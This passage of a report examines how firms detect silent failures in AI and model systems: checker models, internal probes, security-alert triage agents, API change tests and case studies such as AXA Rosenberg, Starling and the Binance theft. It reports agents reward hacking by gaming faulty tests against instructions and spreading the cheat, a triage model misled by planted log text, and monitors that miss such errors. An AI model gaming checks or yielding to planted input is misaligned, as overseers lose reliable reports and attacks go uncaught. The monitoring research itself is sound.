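The most direct check gives a second language model the question, the filing and the answer, and asks whether the filing supports the answer. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested such a checker on questions about US company filings. They had a language model write false answers of nine kinds and confirmed in a separate pass that 3,654 of them were false. The checker missed about 22% of these overall, with rates of 6.8% for wrong numbers and 38.2% for reasoning errors, which include the growth-rate mistake. Perhaps surprisingly, in seven of the nine categories it was more likely to miss answers that strayed further from the correct answer or the filing.

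The published totals imply that false alarms were rare, with the checker flagging about 3% of the roughly 430 sound answers. Its overall accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret because nine in ten test answers were false, and a checker that flagged everything would have scored 89%. A revised version reached 96%, but it was instructed to compare each answer with the correct one, which a firm would not have in live use.

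Balanced tests can also make a monitor look more practical than it is. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) tested a detector that runs on GPT-3.5 on 200 answers to questions about company filings and earnings calls, half of them deliberately falsified. The detector caught 93% of the false answers, and 81% of its alarms were correct, so it also flagged about 22% of the accurate answers. If only 5% of a firm's live answers were wrong, about four in five alarms would be false.

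Checking an answer against a record cannot reveal errors in the record. If a pipeline fault stores last year's filing under this year's date, an answer that matches that filing will still pass the check.

### Agreement, confidence and signals inside the model

A firm can also look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. The firm can ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. It can use the model's confidence, either by checking the probabilities the model gives to the words in its answer or by asking the model whether the answer is true. If the firm runs the model on its own machines, it can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes and estimates whether the answer is wrong.

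*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared these signals on about 6,100 questions about the filings of S&P 500 companies, using three small open models. An answer counted as confident if eight repeated attempts all agreed with it. The last two columns of the table give the AUC, on confident answers only, for ranking wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

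| Model | Unanimous but wrong, share of all answers | AUC of the best confidence signal | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Agreement cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If the assistant divides by the wrong year's revenue in all eight attempts, it will answer 20% eight times. On such answers, the model's stated confidence did little better than guessing, and the probe did best. The probe's advantage was largest for wrong signs and for answers that combined the right figures wrongly. Agreement is useful for less consistent models. Over all of Llama's answers, confident or not, agreement was the best signal that Wang tested, but it requires eight extra answers per question.

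Even with the probe, a firm would miss many errors. If staff could review a fifth of Qwen3's answers, they would catch 45% of the errors by choosing answers based on the probe's score, 37% by asking the model whether each answer was true, and 20% by choosing at random.

Part of the probe's score also comes from superficial features of the text, since a probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 0.63. The probe also transfers poorly between tasks. When Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, its AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, typically to below that of the signals that need less computation. If a firm gives its assistant a new kind of work, the monitor could therefore stop working without the firm noticing. Wang did not test large models. A firm that rents a model through an outside provider also usually cannot see the internal activity that a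 probe needs.

### Assistants that sort security alerts

Security teams use assistants to decide which alerts an analyst should review. An alert that the assistant closes may get no further review, so a false negative is a silent failure. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, along with tools for searching the logs. The attack had caused 225 of the alerts.

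With a single pass and up to three searches, the assistant missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. When it ran three investigations and took a majority vote, it missed 54.2%. Asking the assistant to review its own decisions also reduced accuracy. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

The researchers then built a system of three agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a decision. The second, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges the proposal. The third decides between them and can ask for more evidence. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent analysts about 1% of the harmless ones.

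Most of the improvement probably came from how the first agent gathered evidence, while the second and third agents reduced false positives. The result is therefore weaker support for having a second model read the record than it seems. The judge overturned 31 decisions, all correctly, and in every case the first agent had marked a harmless alert for escalation. The judge never caught an attack that the first agent had missed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone found the same number of attacks as the full system.

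The main test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. The system still performed well in a second scenario, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts, but both scenarios come from the same family of recordings.

A simpler warning sign in the original assistants' logs is an alert closed after every search came back empty. One assistant closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. It apparently treated an empty search as evidence of safety. A monitor could send every closure based only on empty searches to an analyst. In this test, that would have recovered 211 of the 602 attack alerts missed across the five original methods, but it would also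 have reopened more than four harmless alerts for each attack alert recovered.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar problem in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. The language model removed 90% of the false positives it reviewed, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. It dismissed more when attackers had planted an innocent explanation in the log fields they controlled, even though its instructions were to distrust those fields. A monitor that reads the same fields could be misled in the same way.

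Canale reduced the damage by using fixed rules to decide which alerts the model could close. In three simulated runs, the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but in three new runs it closed four. The complete system found only 61% of attacks in the first three runs and 57% in the next three, partly because many attacks never reached the model, so reading its decisions would not have revealed them.

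Other tests give much better results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98% of alerts correctly on one dataset, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96%. On a second dataset, each found four of the five attacks. Newer models and the choice of alerts may each explain part of the difference. A security team should test an assistant on its own past alerts before relying on either result.

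### Fixed test cases for an unannounced change

A firm that rents a language model can also run the same test cases every day to check whether the provider has changed it, but it has to allow for answers that vary even when nothing has changed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with inputs for which the model is almost evenly split between two or more first words. Even a tiny change to the model can tip the balance. Their method has three steps:

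1. Send the model many random inputs, three times each, at the setting that makes its answers least random.
2. Keep the inputs that produced more than one answer, and sample them further to establish the normal mix of answers.
3. Send the same inputs later, and raise an alarm if the mix has changed.

The researchers tested this on 131 services from 34 providers. On most of them, finding suitable inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the model's answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that when a provider shares the probabilities behind each word, prompts of a single token (a word or part of one) could reveal a change as small as one step of further training.

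A firm cannot tell from these methods whether the change did any harm. A new graphics chip at the provider might trigger an alarm even though the answers are just as good. So the firm also needs a fixed set of its own tasks with known answers, such as questions about old filings and alerts that analysts have already resolved. Suppose an assistant normally gets about 180 of 200 such tasks right. Chance could move the count by about eight in either direction, so a fall to 160 would be obvious after one day, while a fall to 175 would take longer to confirm.

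Sending more test requests also helps catch intermittent faults sooner. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, one test request a day would encounter it about once a week, while twenty a day would have a 97% chance of encountering it on the first day.

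Fixed test cases cannot reveal a change in the world, so an assistant can pass all of them while failing on a new kind of fraud.

### Agents whose metrics stay healthy

Agents can also fail between steps. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven ways this happens in production. In one case, an agent matched a request to the wrong client, retrieved that client's profile, applied the risk rules correctly and produced a consistent answer about the wrong person. A second model reading the record of actions could easily approve every step. In another case, a profile service timed out and returned old or default values in the correct format, so the agent approved requests it should have refused. A monitor could have caught this by tracking how many tool responses were incomplete.

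The paper's best-known result is weaker than it sounds because Pandey built it into a simulation. Accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weekly periods, while the diversity of an agent's outputs falls about 6.5-fold. Pandey held accuracy at that level by design and drew 100 outputs from 20 categories at the start and from three at the end. The diversity score is the number of different output categories divided by the number of outputs, so using fewer categories lowered it.

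The proposed warning signs were not consistent either. Entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories in use, fell in the third week but returned to its normal level in the fourth, even though the outputs still came from only eight categories.

Pandey also reports that no standard metric detected more than two of the seven failure modes. This figure comes from a table that appears to record Pandey's own judgement, and the table marks even those two detections as partial or delayed. The experiments cover only four of the modes. Bajaj cites the flat accuracy as empirical evidence of evaluation blindness, and discloses that Pandey was the independent annotator for Bajaj's study. The list of failure modes is a useful guide to what a firm should monitor, but Pandey's numbers are not evidence of how often standard metrics miss real failures.

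Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, offers better evidence from a live personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, an error page got into the material a language model was summarising. The model misreported it as a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent this to the user as a normal news digest.

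The user noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents. A review of 15 incidents found that the system's rule-based checks had prevented none of them, but the checks added afterwards would stop 87% from recurring. Some monitors had also failed silently. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months, and now deliberately breaks parts of the system to confirm that each alarm works.

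This is one person's system, and Wu classified the incidents with help from the AI model that had helped build it. A bank has more staff, but its systems produce far more outputs than they could read.

### Errors that spread between agents

When several agents share their work, one agent's error can change what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

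When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the shared record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, the share cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds.

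A monitor that assumes agents err independently can miss cheating when one agent sees another's work. Suppose a firm gives two agents the same task and raises an alarm when their answers differ. If each cheats 7% of the time independently, both will cheat on about 0.5% of tasks. If the second agent first sees the other's accepted work, Vaid's rates imply that both will cheat on about 6.6% of tasks (0.07 × 0.94). Their answers may then agree, in which case the monitor would raise no alarm. Adding more agents would help little if they all read the same record, as with the monitors in Nagaraj and Lee's model that all read the same log. A firm that uses agreement as a check should therefore keep the agents from seeing one another's work until they have answered.

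Timing also affected how well warnings worked. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted that cheat. A monitor that samples finished work once a day could be too late to stop cheating from spreading.

Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid did not test banks or security teams. In most of the experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat, so the results do not show how often such episodes begin in live systems. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

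## Documented failures: what they cost and how long they ran

Regulators, courts and a few of the firms involved have described some silent failures in enough detail to show when each began, who noticed it and what it cost. Most of these failures occurred in fixed code or rules rather than in models that learned from data. A coding error is easier to prove than a gradual decline in how well a model fits its customers, so these cases are easier to bring to court. They are still relevant to learned models because the faulty systems kept producing output that looked normal, and the checks that would have exposed the faults also work on learned models.

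### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment manager owned by the French insurer AXA, ran its clients' portfolios with a quantitative model created by its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the model made investment decisions with little human involvement. One part scored companies on their earnings and valuation. Another estimated risk, including the "common-factor" risk that many stocks share, for example because they are in the same industry. An optimiser then weighed the scores against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

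Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reports that an error in ordinary program code mis-scaled the numbers passed from the risk model to the optimiser, so the optimiser gave common-factor risk far too little weight.

An example with invented numbers shows how such an error can go unnoticed. Suppose a portfolio has a stock-specific risk of 20% and a common-factor risk of 15%. If the two are independent, the total risk is √(20² + 15²), or 25%. If the code passes the common-factor risk as 0.15 instead of 15, the optimiser computes √(20² + 0.15²), which is about 20%. Doubling the common-factor risk raises the true total to 36%, but the optimiser still computes about 20% and continues to recommend portfolios that look reasonable.

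The SEC dated the start of AXA Rosenberg's coding error to April 2007, according to CBS News' *AXA Rosenberg Paying $242M To Settle Case On Code*, but court papers cited in Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) dated it to January 2007. An employee discovered the error in late June 2009 and raised it at a meeting with senior staff. The SEC (2011) found that Barr Rosenberg told colleagues to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it immediately.

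Clients were already asking why their portfolios were doing badly. The firm blamed other causes and told them the model was controlling risk correctly. In October 2009, Rosenberg denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. Programmers corrected the code between September and November, and the chief executive learned of the problem only in November. The firm told SEC examiners in late March 2010, after hearing that an examination was coming, and told its clients on 15 April. The error had run for about 26 months, counting from April 2007, before anyone found it, and clients waited another nine and a half months to be told.

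According to the SEC, the error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. The delay in fixing it added to the losses. If the losses had built up evenly until November 2009, about $35 million would have come in the five months after the error was discovered, but the true figure could be very different because markets were turbulent in 2008.

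Secrecy within the firm made the error easier to hide. According to the law firm Cadwalader, only a small group had full access to the code, and none of its members had compliance duties. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that quantitative managers often isolate their models to protect trade secrets. One senior executive, who had argued for telling the chief executive, later cooperated with investigators, and the SEC (2012) took no action against him.

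The simplest test would have been to double the common-factor inputs for an old portfolio and see whether the recommendation changed. This test requires no market outcomes and would probably have exposed the error on the first day. The firm could also have compared forecast risk with actual risk. In the invented example, 60 days of returns would give about an 80% chance of telling a true risk of 25% from a forecast of 20%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The financial crisis would have made that comparison harder to interpret, since volatility rose almost everywhere.

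### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment adviser, uses many statistical models to forecast how securities will perform. These are closer to learned models than AXA Rosenberg's optimiser was, but they failed because a person altered them. According to the SEC complaint summarised in FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma*, an employee secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

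The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) reports that prosecutors also indicted him. They allege that Two Sigma paid him about $23 million for a year in which his models seemed successful, and that when the company uncovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

The changes left some clients at least $165 million worse off and others more than $400 million better off. Clients gained about $235 million overall, so a monitor that tracked total profit would have shown no sign of a problem. Even a monitor for each fund would have had to separate the effect of the changes from normal market movements.

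A better signal was the growing similarity between models. Suppose a firm bets $10 million on each of two unrelated forecasts. If someone changes the second model to copy the first, the firm has $20 million bet on one forecast, although its records still show two. A monitor can measure the correlation between the two sets of forecasts without waiting to see whether either is right. If each model covers 500 securities, a rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.9 would be obvious in a single day's output. Correlation can also rise for innocent reasons, such as a market shock that affects every model, so the monitor would need to compare the suspicious pair with other pairs.

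An even simpler check compares each live model's parameters with the last approved version every night. It would have revealed the first unauthorised change within a day, if the person making the change could not also edit the approved copy.

The SEC (2025) found that Two Sigma employees had identified the underlying vulnerabilities in some of the firm's models by March 2019, at least 32 months before the alleged changes began, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected clients and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also cover a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules.

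### Starling Bank

Starling is a British bank that operates through a smartphone app. UK law forbids banks from serving people under financial sanctions, so Starling's software compares customers' details with an official sanctions list, using rules rather than a learned model.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a failure in software that checked customers against a sanctions list. A wrong setting, which dated from July 2017, limited the comparison to listed people with UK citizenship or residency, so the software checked customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. It produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers from 1 July 2022 to 30 January 2023. Compliance staff discovered the problem during a review they started in January 2023. At least one person on the list had opened an account.

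Starling kept no figures on how many sanctions alerts it received, so nobody could see that the number had fallen to zero. After correcting the setting, it screened 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts, or roughly 14 per 1,000 customers. At that rate, and if alerts are independent, a working system would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing no alerts for 1,000 new customers.

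Starling could have tested its screening by entering an invented customer with the details of a randomly chosen person from the list. The faulty setting excluded 3,049 of the 3,088 people, so one such test would have had about a 99% chance of exposing the fault. Counting alerts might not have exposed it in the first five years, when a few matches could have made the system look healthy. Starling had no formal method for testing its screening and no record that anyone had ever tested it.

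In March 2021, the FCA warned Starling in writing that the bank was in practice screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have links to it, which contradicted the bank's own policy. Starling had accepted some of the risk with little explanation. Its own review found the incorrect setting nearly two years after the warning.

The FCA fined Starling £28.96 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The fine also covers weaknesses in payment screening and the 54,359 accounts Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Some of these accounts came from another silent failure, in which a control failed to update and let 294 customers open new accounts after the bank had removed them over financial crime concerns. Staff fixed the control within a day of finding the fault, but told the FCA only a month later.

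### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, which rejects the accusation. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the exchange's own account:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues.
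2. In September, attackers conducted a fake job interview with another engineer and persuaded him to download a coding exercise that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. On one, they found a permission that let them deploy software on Binance's systems.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program and launch the theft.

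Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* adds that security software on the second engineer's computer did not detect the malware. Because of this false negative, there was no alert, and the computer looked safe for weeks. The AI tool may have been working normally and following instructions from someone who had taken over an employee's computer.

People disagree about how much the tool mattered. The day after the theft, before Binance published its findings on 3 November, two security and cryptocurrency specialists quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had played a part. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the exchange's later statement, which lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques.

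Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. The rest relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad deployment permission. Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead warns in Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* that AI helps attackers find flaws in code. Binance's account of this theft does not depend on that claim, though it may be true in general.

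The dispute is about whether the tool could do anything the hijacked engineer could not. The attack depended on the tool if it had access to the other two computers and he did not. If it only saved the attackers some typing, they might have succeeded without it. None of these accounts explains what the tool did, so the theft is good evidence that a company's internal AI tools can be part of an attack, but not that the attack required one.

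The stolen funds left five internet-connected wallets without going through Binance's normal withdrawal process, so the simplest safeguard would have been to match every outgoing transaction to a withdrawal request before signing it. An alarm that relied on a person to respond would have been too slow for most of the money, which moved in about 20 minutes, according to an estimate by the blockchain analysts TRM Labs cited in Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation*. TRM also found that the attackers had made test transactions and deployed malicious code at least 36 hours earlier. This activity could have given an early warning if Binance had been able to connect it with its own wallets.

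Segal also points out that employees who suspect a job interview infected their work computer might not report it, because they would have to admit to looking for another job. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish people for such reports. He has no evidence that anyone at Binance stayed silent for this reason, and his company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but the advice would take little effort to follow.

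### Cases closer to learned models

The loss of Microsoft security logs in September 2024 was another security failure in ordinary software. A drop in the number of records per hour could have served as a warning, but quiet nights also produce few records. A test record sent every minute is a better signal, because if several in a row fail to arrive, the customer knows the connection has broken.

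The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that Coinkite, a Canadian company, used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard devices, which store the keys to people's bitcoin. The tools missed a critical flaw in how software components interacted, and attackers exploited it to steal more than $100 million. A review that finds nothing produces the same clean report whether or not the code is safe. Coinkite could have measured the risk by planting known flaws in copies of the code, including some that involve several components, and counting how many the tools found.

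This case is weakly documented because the OECD's summary is machine-written. The case also does not show that the AI tools caused the loss. They did not create the flaw, and human reviewers might have missed it too. The tools did harm only if Coinkite relied on them instead of a check that would have found the flaw.

Zillow's is probably the best-known failure of a learned model in finance. The US property company closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its price forecasts proved unreliable. The failure could not go unnoticed for long, because each resale showed how accurate the forecast for that house had been. A bad loan model can run for longer, and a lender that discovers one has little reason to publish the details unless a regulator or court forces it to.

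### What the failures cost

Adding clients' losses to the compensation they received counts the same money twice. AXA Rosenberg's clients lost $217 million, and the firm later paid them the same amount in compensation, which moved the loss from the clients to the firm. The later lawsuit cost another $65 million, and the firm and Rosenberg paid $27.5 million in penalties. The total was about $310 million, or 1.4 times the original loss. At Two Sigma, compensation and penalties came to $255 million.

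Binance promised from the start to cover its customers' losses, so the company bore the direct loss. By 3 November, it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which left about $3.45 billion beyond its reach. Binance also says that it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. The one known attack that succeeded caused a record loss, so a detection rate that counts every attack equally can be a poor guide to a firm's risk.

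Fines bore little relation to the size of the loss. The penalties in the AXA Rosenberg case equalled about 13% of the clients' losses, compared with 55% for Two Sigma, and the FCA fined Starling without quantifying customer losses. In all three cases, the authorities focused on the firm's conduct. AXA Rosenberg had concealed an error, Two Sigma had left a known weakness in place, and Starling had not maintained adequate controls. A firm that installs a monitor and then ignores its alarms may face a harsher penalty than one that never knew of the problem, although none of these cases is a direct test of that.

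Finding everything a faulty system missed can take far more work than fixing the fault. Starling changed and tested its screening settings within two weeks of finding the problem, but then had to check for what the system might have missed. Besides the 48,000 customer alerts, a review of almost 4 million past payments, which ran from May 2023 to September 2024, produced 795,712 more. At five minutes per alert, checking them all by hand would take about 70,000 hours, or nearly 40 years for one full-time employee. Software may have cleared many of the alerts, so the true figure could be much lower.

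The cost to wrongly refused customers is the hardest to find. Equifax's faulty credit scores in 2022 could have led lenders to deny people loans or charge them higher interest rates. The company later agreed to pay about $100 million over the errors, but that payment does not measure what those people lost. Binance suspended all withdrawals for about three days, which also kept honest customers from their money. Firms usually record the money they pay out, but their accounts do not show the customers who give up and go elsewhere. All of these figures also exclude client withdrawals and falls in share prices.

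The faster losses accumulate, the more often a monitor needs to run. AXA Rosenberg's clients lost an average of about $7 million a month, and the affected Two Sigma clients lost about $8 million. A monthly check could have prevented most of either loss if someone had acted on it, but at Binance it would almost certainly have come too late.

### How common silent failures are

These cases cannot show how often AI systems fail silently. Bajaj tried to find out by reviewing 36 public incidents, and counted 19 silent failures. Starling's failure is a clear case of what Bajaj calls "evaluation blindness", because the bank did not measure the one thing that had changed. The following table, calculated from Bajaj's percentages, breaks down the incidents by type.

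| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 19 |

Bajaj defines all evaluation failures, where the measurements are at fault, as silent. Excluding them lowers the share of silent incidents from 53% to 45% (14 of 31). The sample is also small. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval would be about 37% to 68% for the full collection and 29% to 62% without the evaluation failures.

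The "silent" label may not be reliable. Bajaj assigned the labels, and a second person checked the type of failure for 20 of the incidents and agreed every time, but did not check whether the failures were silent. Bajaj defines silent failures as those that take weeks to months to discover. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance incidents carry the label, yet the median discovery time for that category is 72 hours. If that median includes all 13, at least two of the eight were discovered within three days.

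Two of Bajaj's examples suggest that the labels don't follow the definition consistently. In March 2023, developers reported that GPT-4 had started to behave differently without any announcement. The change took about a week to be noticed, and Bajaj labels it "silent". In another example, a model's answers grew longer for three weeks before anyone noticed, yet Bajaj labels it "delayed". That example is a composite of anonymised cases, so it does not affect the count of 19.

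Some of the incidents in Bajaj's collection are not silent AI failures. The British Post Office's Horizon system, whose accounting errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices, was conventional accounting software. A ChatGPT outage involved an AI product, but users could see it at once.

Few of the examples resemble a bank's credit model or a malware detector. The closest is an assistant that for 120 days gave old guidance on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, because it relied on an outdated index. The paper lists both real incidents and composites without labeling which this one is.

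Bajaj's 53% share for silent failures could be too low or too high, because the count includes only incidents that became public. Undiscovered failures are missing, and since all of them are silent, the true share could be higher. But brief outages that engineers fix within an hour rarely lead to a lawsuit or a regulatory filing, and including all of them would lower the share. The count is good evidence that silent failures are a substantial part of public AI incidents, but a bank or security team could not apply the 53% rate to its own systems.

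### The cases compared

In the three financial cases, people inside the firm found the fault, rather than an automated monitor. An employee found AXA Rosenberg's error, Two Sigma uncovered the altered models, and Starling's compliance staff noticed the missing alerts. These firms mostly had what Bajaj calls incidental blindness, because an inexpensive and familiar check would have revealed the problem. This is partly a result of which cases become public, since a failure that no available check can reveal is less likely to appear in a regulator's report.

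Earlier alarms alone would not have been enough, because each firm had some warning and either did not act on it or did too little. AXA Rosenberg's clients complained, Two Sigma's employees identified the weakness, the FCA wrote to Starling, and Binance detected the first intrusion four months before the theft.

| Case and system | Cause | Start and discovery | Who noticed | Loss | Simplest signal |
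|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg: fixed code | Wrong scaling of risk estimates | April 2007 to June 2009; clients told April 2010 | An employee | $217 million | Portfolio does not change when risk inputs double |
| Two Sigma: statistical forecasting models | Alleged secret changes by an employee | November 2021 to August 2023 | The firm | $165 million for some clients; others gained over $400 million | Live parameters differ from the approved copy; forecasts become more alike |
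| Starling: fixed rules | Wrong setting excluded most of the sanctions list | July 2017 to January 2023 | Compliance staff | No customer loss published; £29 million fine, partly for other failings | Invented customer with a listed person's details produces no alert |
| Microsoft: logging software | Bug introduced while fixing another | September 2024 | Microsoft notified customers | No figure published | Regular test records stop arriving |
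| Coldcard: AI code review | Tools missed a flaw between components | Reported August 2026 | The theft exposed it | Over $100 million | Tools miss flaws planted as a test |
| Binance: security software and an internal AI tool | Stolen access, undetected malware and a hijacked tool | June to October 2026 | Binance detected the June intrusion; the theft exposed the rest | About $6.3 billion, of which $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted | Outgoing transaction has no matching withdrawal request |

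## How firms monitor their systems and what supervisors require

Simple checks would have exposed most of the documented failures, but surveys suggest that many firms examine an AI system more closely before launch than after.

### What firms report about their own monitoring

The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms were using AI and described 2% of their uses as fully autonomous. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the sample was 118 firms and that 46% of those using AI had only a partial understanding of it. Firms judged their own understanding, so a candid firm with good monitors might have given the same answer as a careless one.

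The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found that 86% of 196 firms were using AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns against reading too much into the increase, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had both changed. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. The 2024 edition also gave a figure of 2% for autonomy, but as a share of AI uses rather than firms, so the matching figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

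Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval and review before launch were common, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less so. This is the most relevant finding for silent failures, because a review before launch can catch a model that was never sound but not one that starts to fail a year later.

Firms also know less about the systems they buy. For systems built in-house, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside providers. Where an outside system was highly important, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. A bank cannot learn from a vendor's assurance how well a model works on the bank's own customers, and the model may change after the vendor gives that assurance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium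 minutes* (February 2026), members of an official advisory group complained that vendors often update their systems at short notice.

The widely quoted figure that 72% of US banks lack AI kill switches and failure reporting is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software and services to banks. Asked about preparations for an AI incident, about 38% said their institution was least prepared to report an AI failure to regulators. Another 34% chose kill switches, which are procedures for shutting down a model. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, added the two shares and presented the sum in the headline as the share of banks without these measures, but a bank can have a measure in place and still be least prepared in that area.

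"Least prepared" is a relative ranking, so even a well-prepared bank has a least prepared area. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) also describes the two areas as those of weakest preparedness, although the press release says kill-switch protocols "aren't in place" for the 34%. The respondents were individuals, so some banks may be counted more than once.

The research firm FT Longitude, working with SAS and Microsoft, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 42% of the banks had no defined kill switch for a model that crosses preset limits, and only 19% had real-time monitoring for model drift. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI software, and SAS also sells risk-management products to banks, so they benefit if banks feel unprepared.

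The other 81% may still have some monitoring. A lender whose borrowers change over months may need only a weekly check, whereas a payment network may need one every few minutes. More worryingly, 92% of respondents knew of at least one language model at their bank that was built or run outside the formal controls. A bank cannot monitor a model that is missing from its inventory, so it needs a complete list of models before it can start any of the checks.

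### Why alarms go unanswered

A firm with a monitor may still fail to act on its warnings. AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma, Starling and Binance all had some warning before they discovered the full problem. One reason is the number of false alarms. Suppose a bank runs five checks on each of 50 models, and each check raises one false alarm a year. Staff then receive 250 false alarms a year, about one every working day. If each model fails once every two years and each failure triggers one alarm, only one alarm in 11 is genuine.

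The bank could respond only when two checks raise an alarm in the same week. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 250 a year to about 10, but they often occur together. An advertising campaign can change the incoming data, the approval rate and the label-free estimate at once, even if the model handles the new customers well. Solozobov's combined monitor had this problem on LendingClub loans, where all four checks had triggered by 2012.

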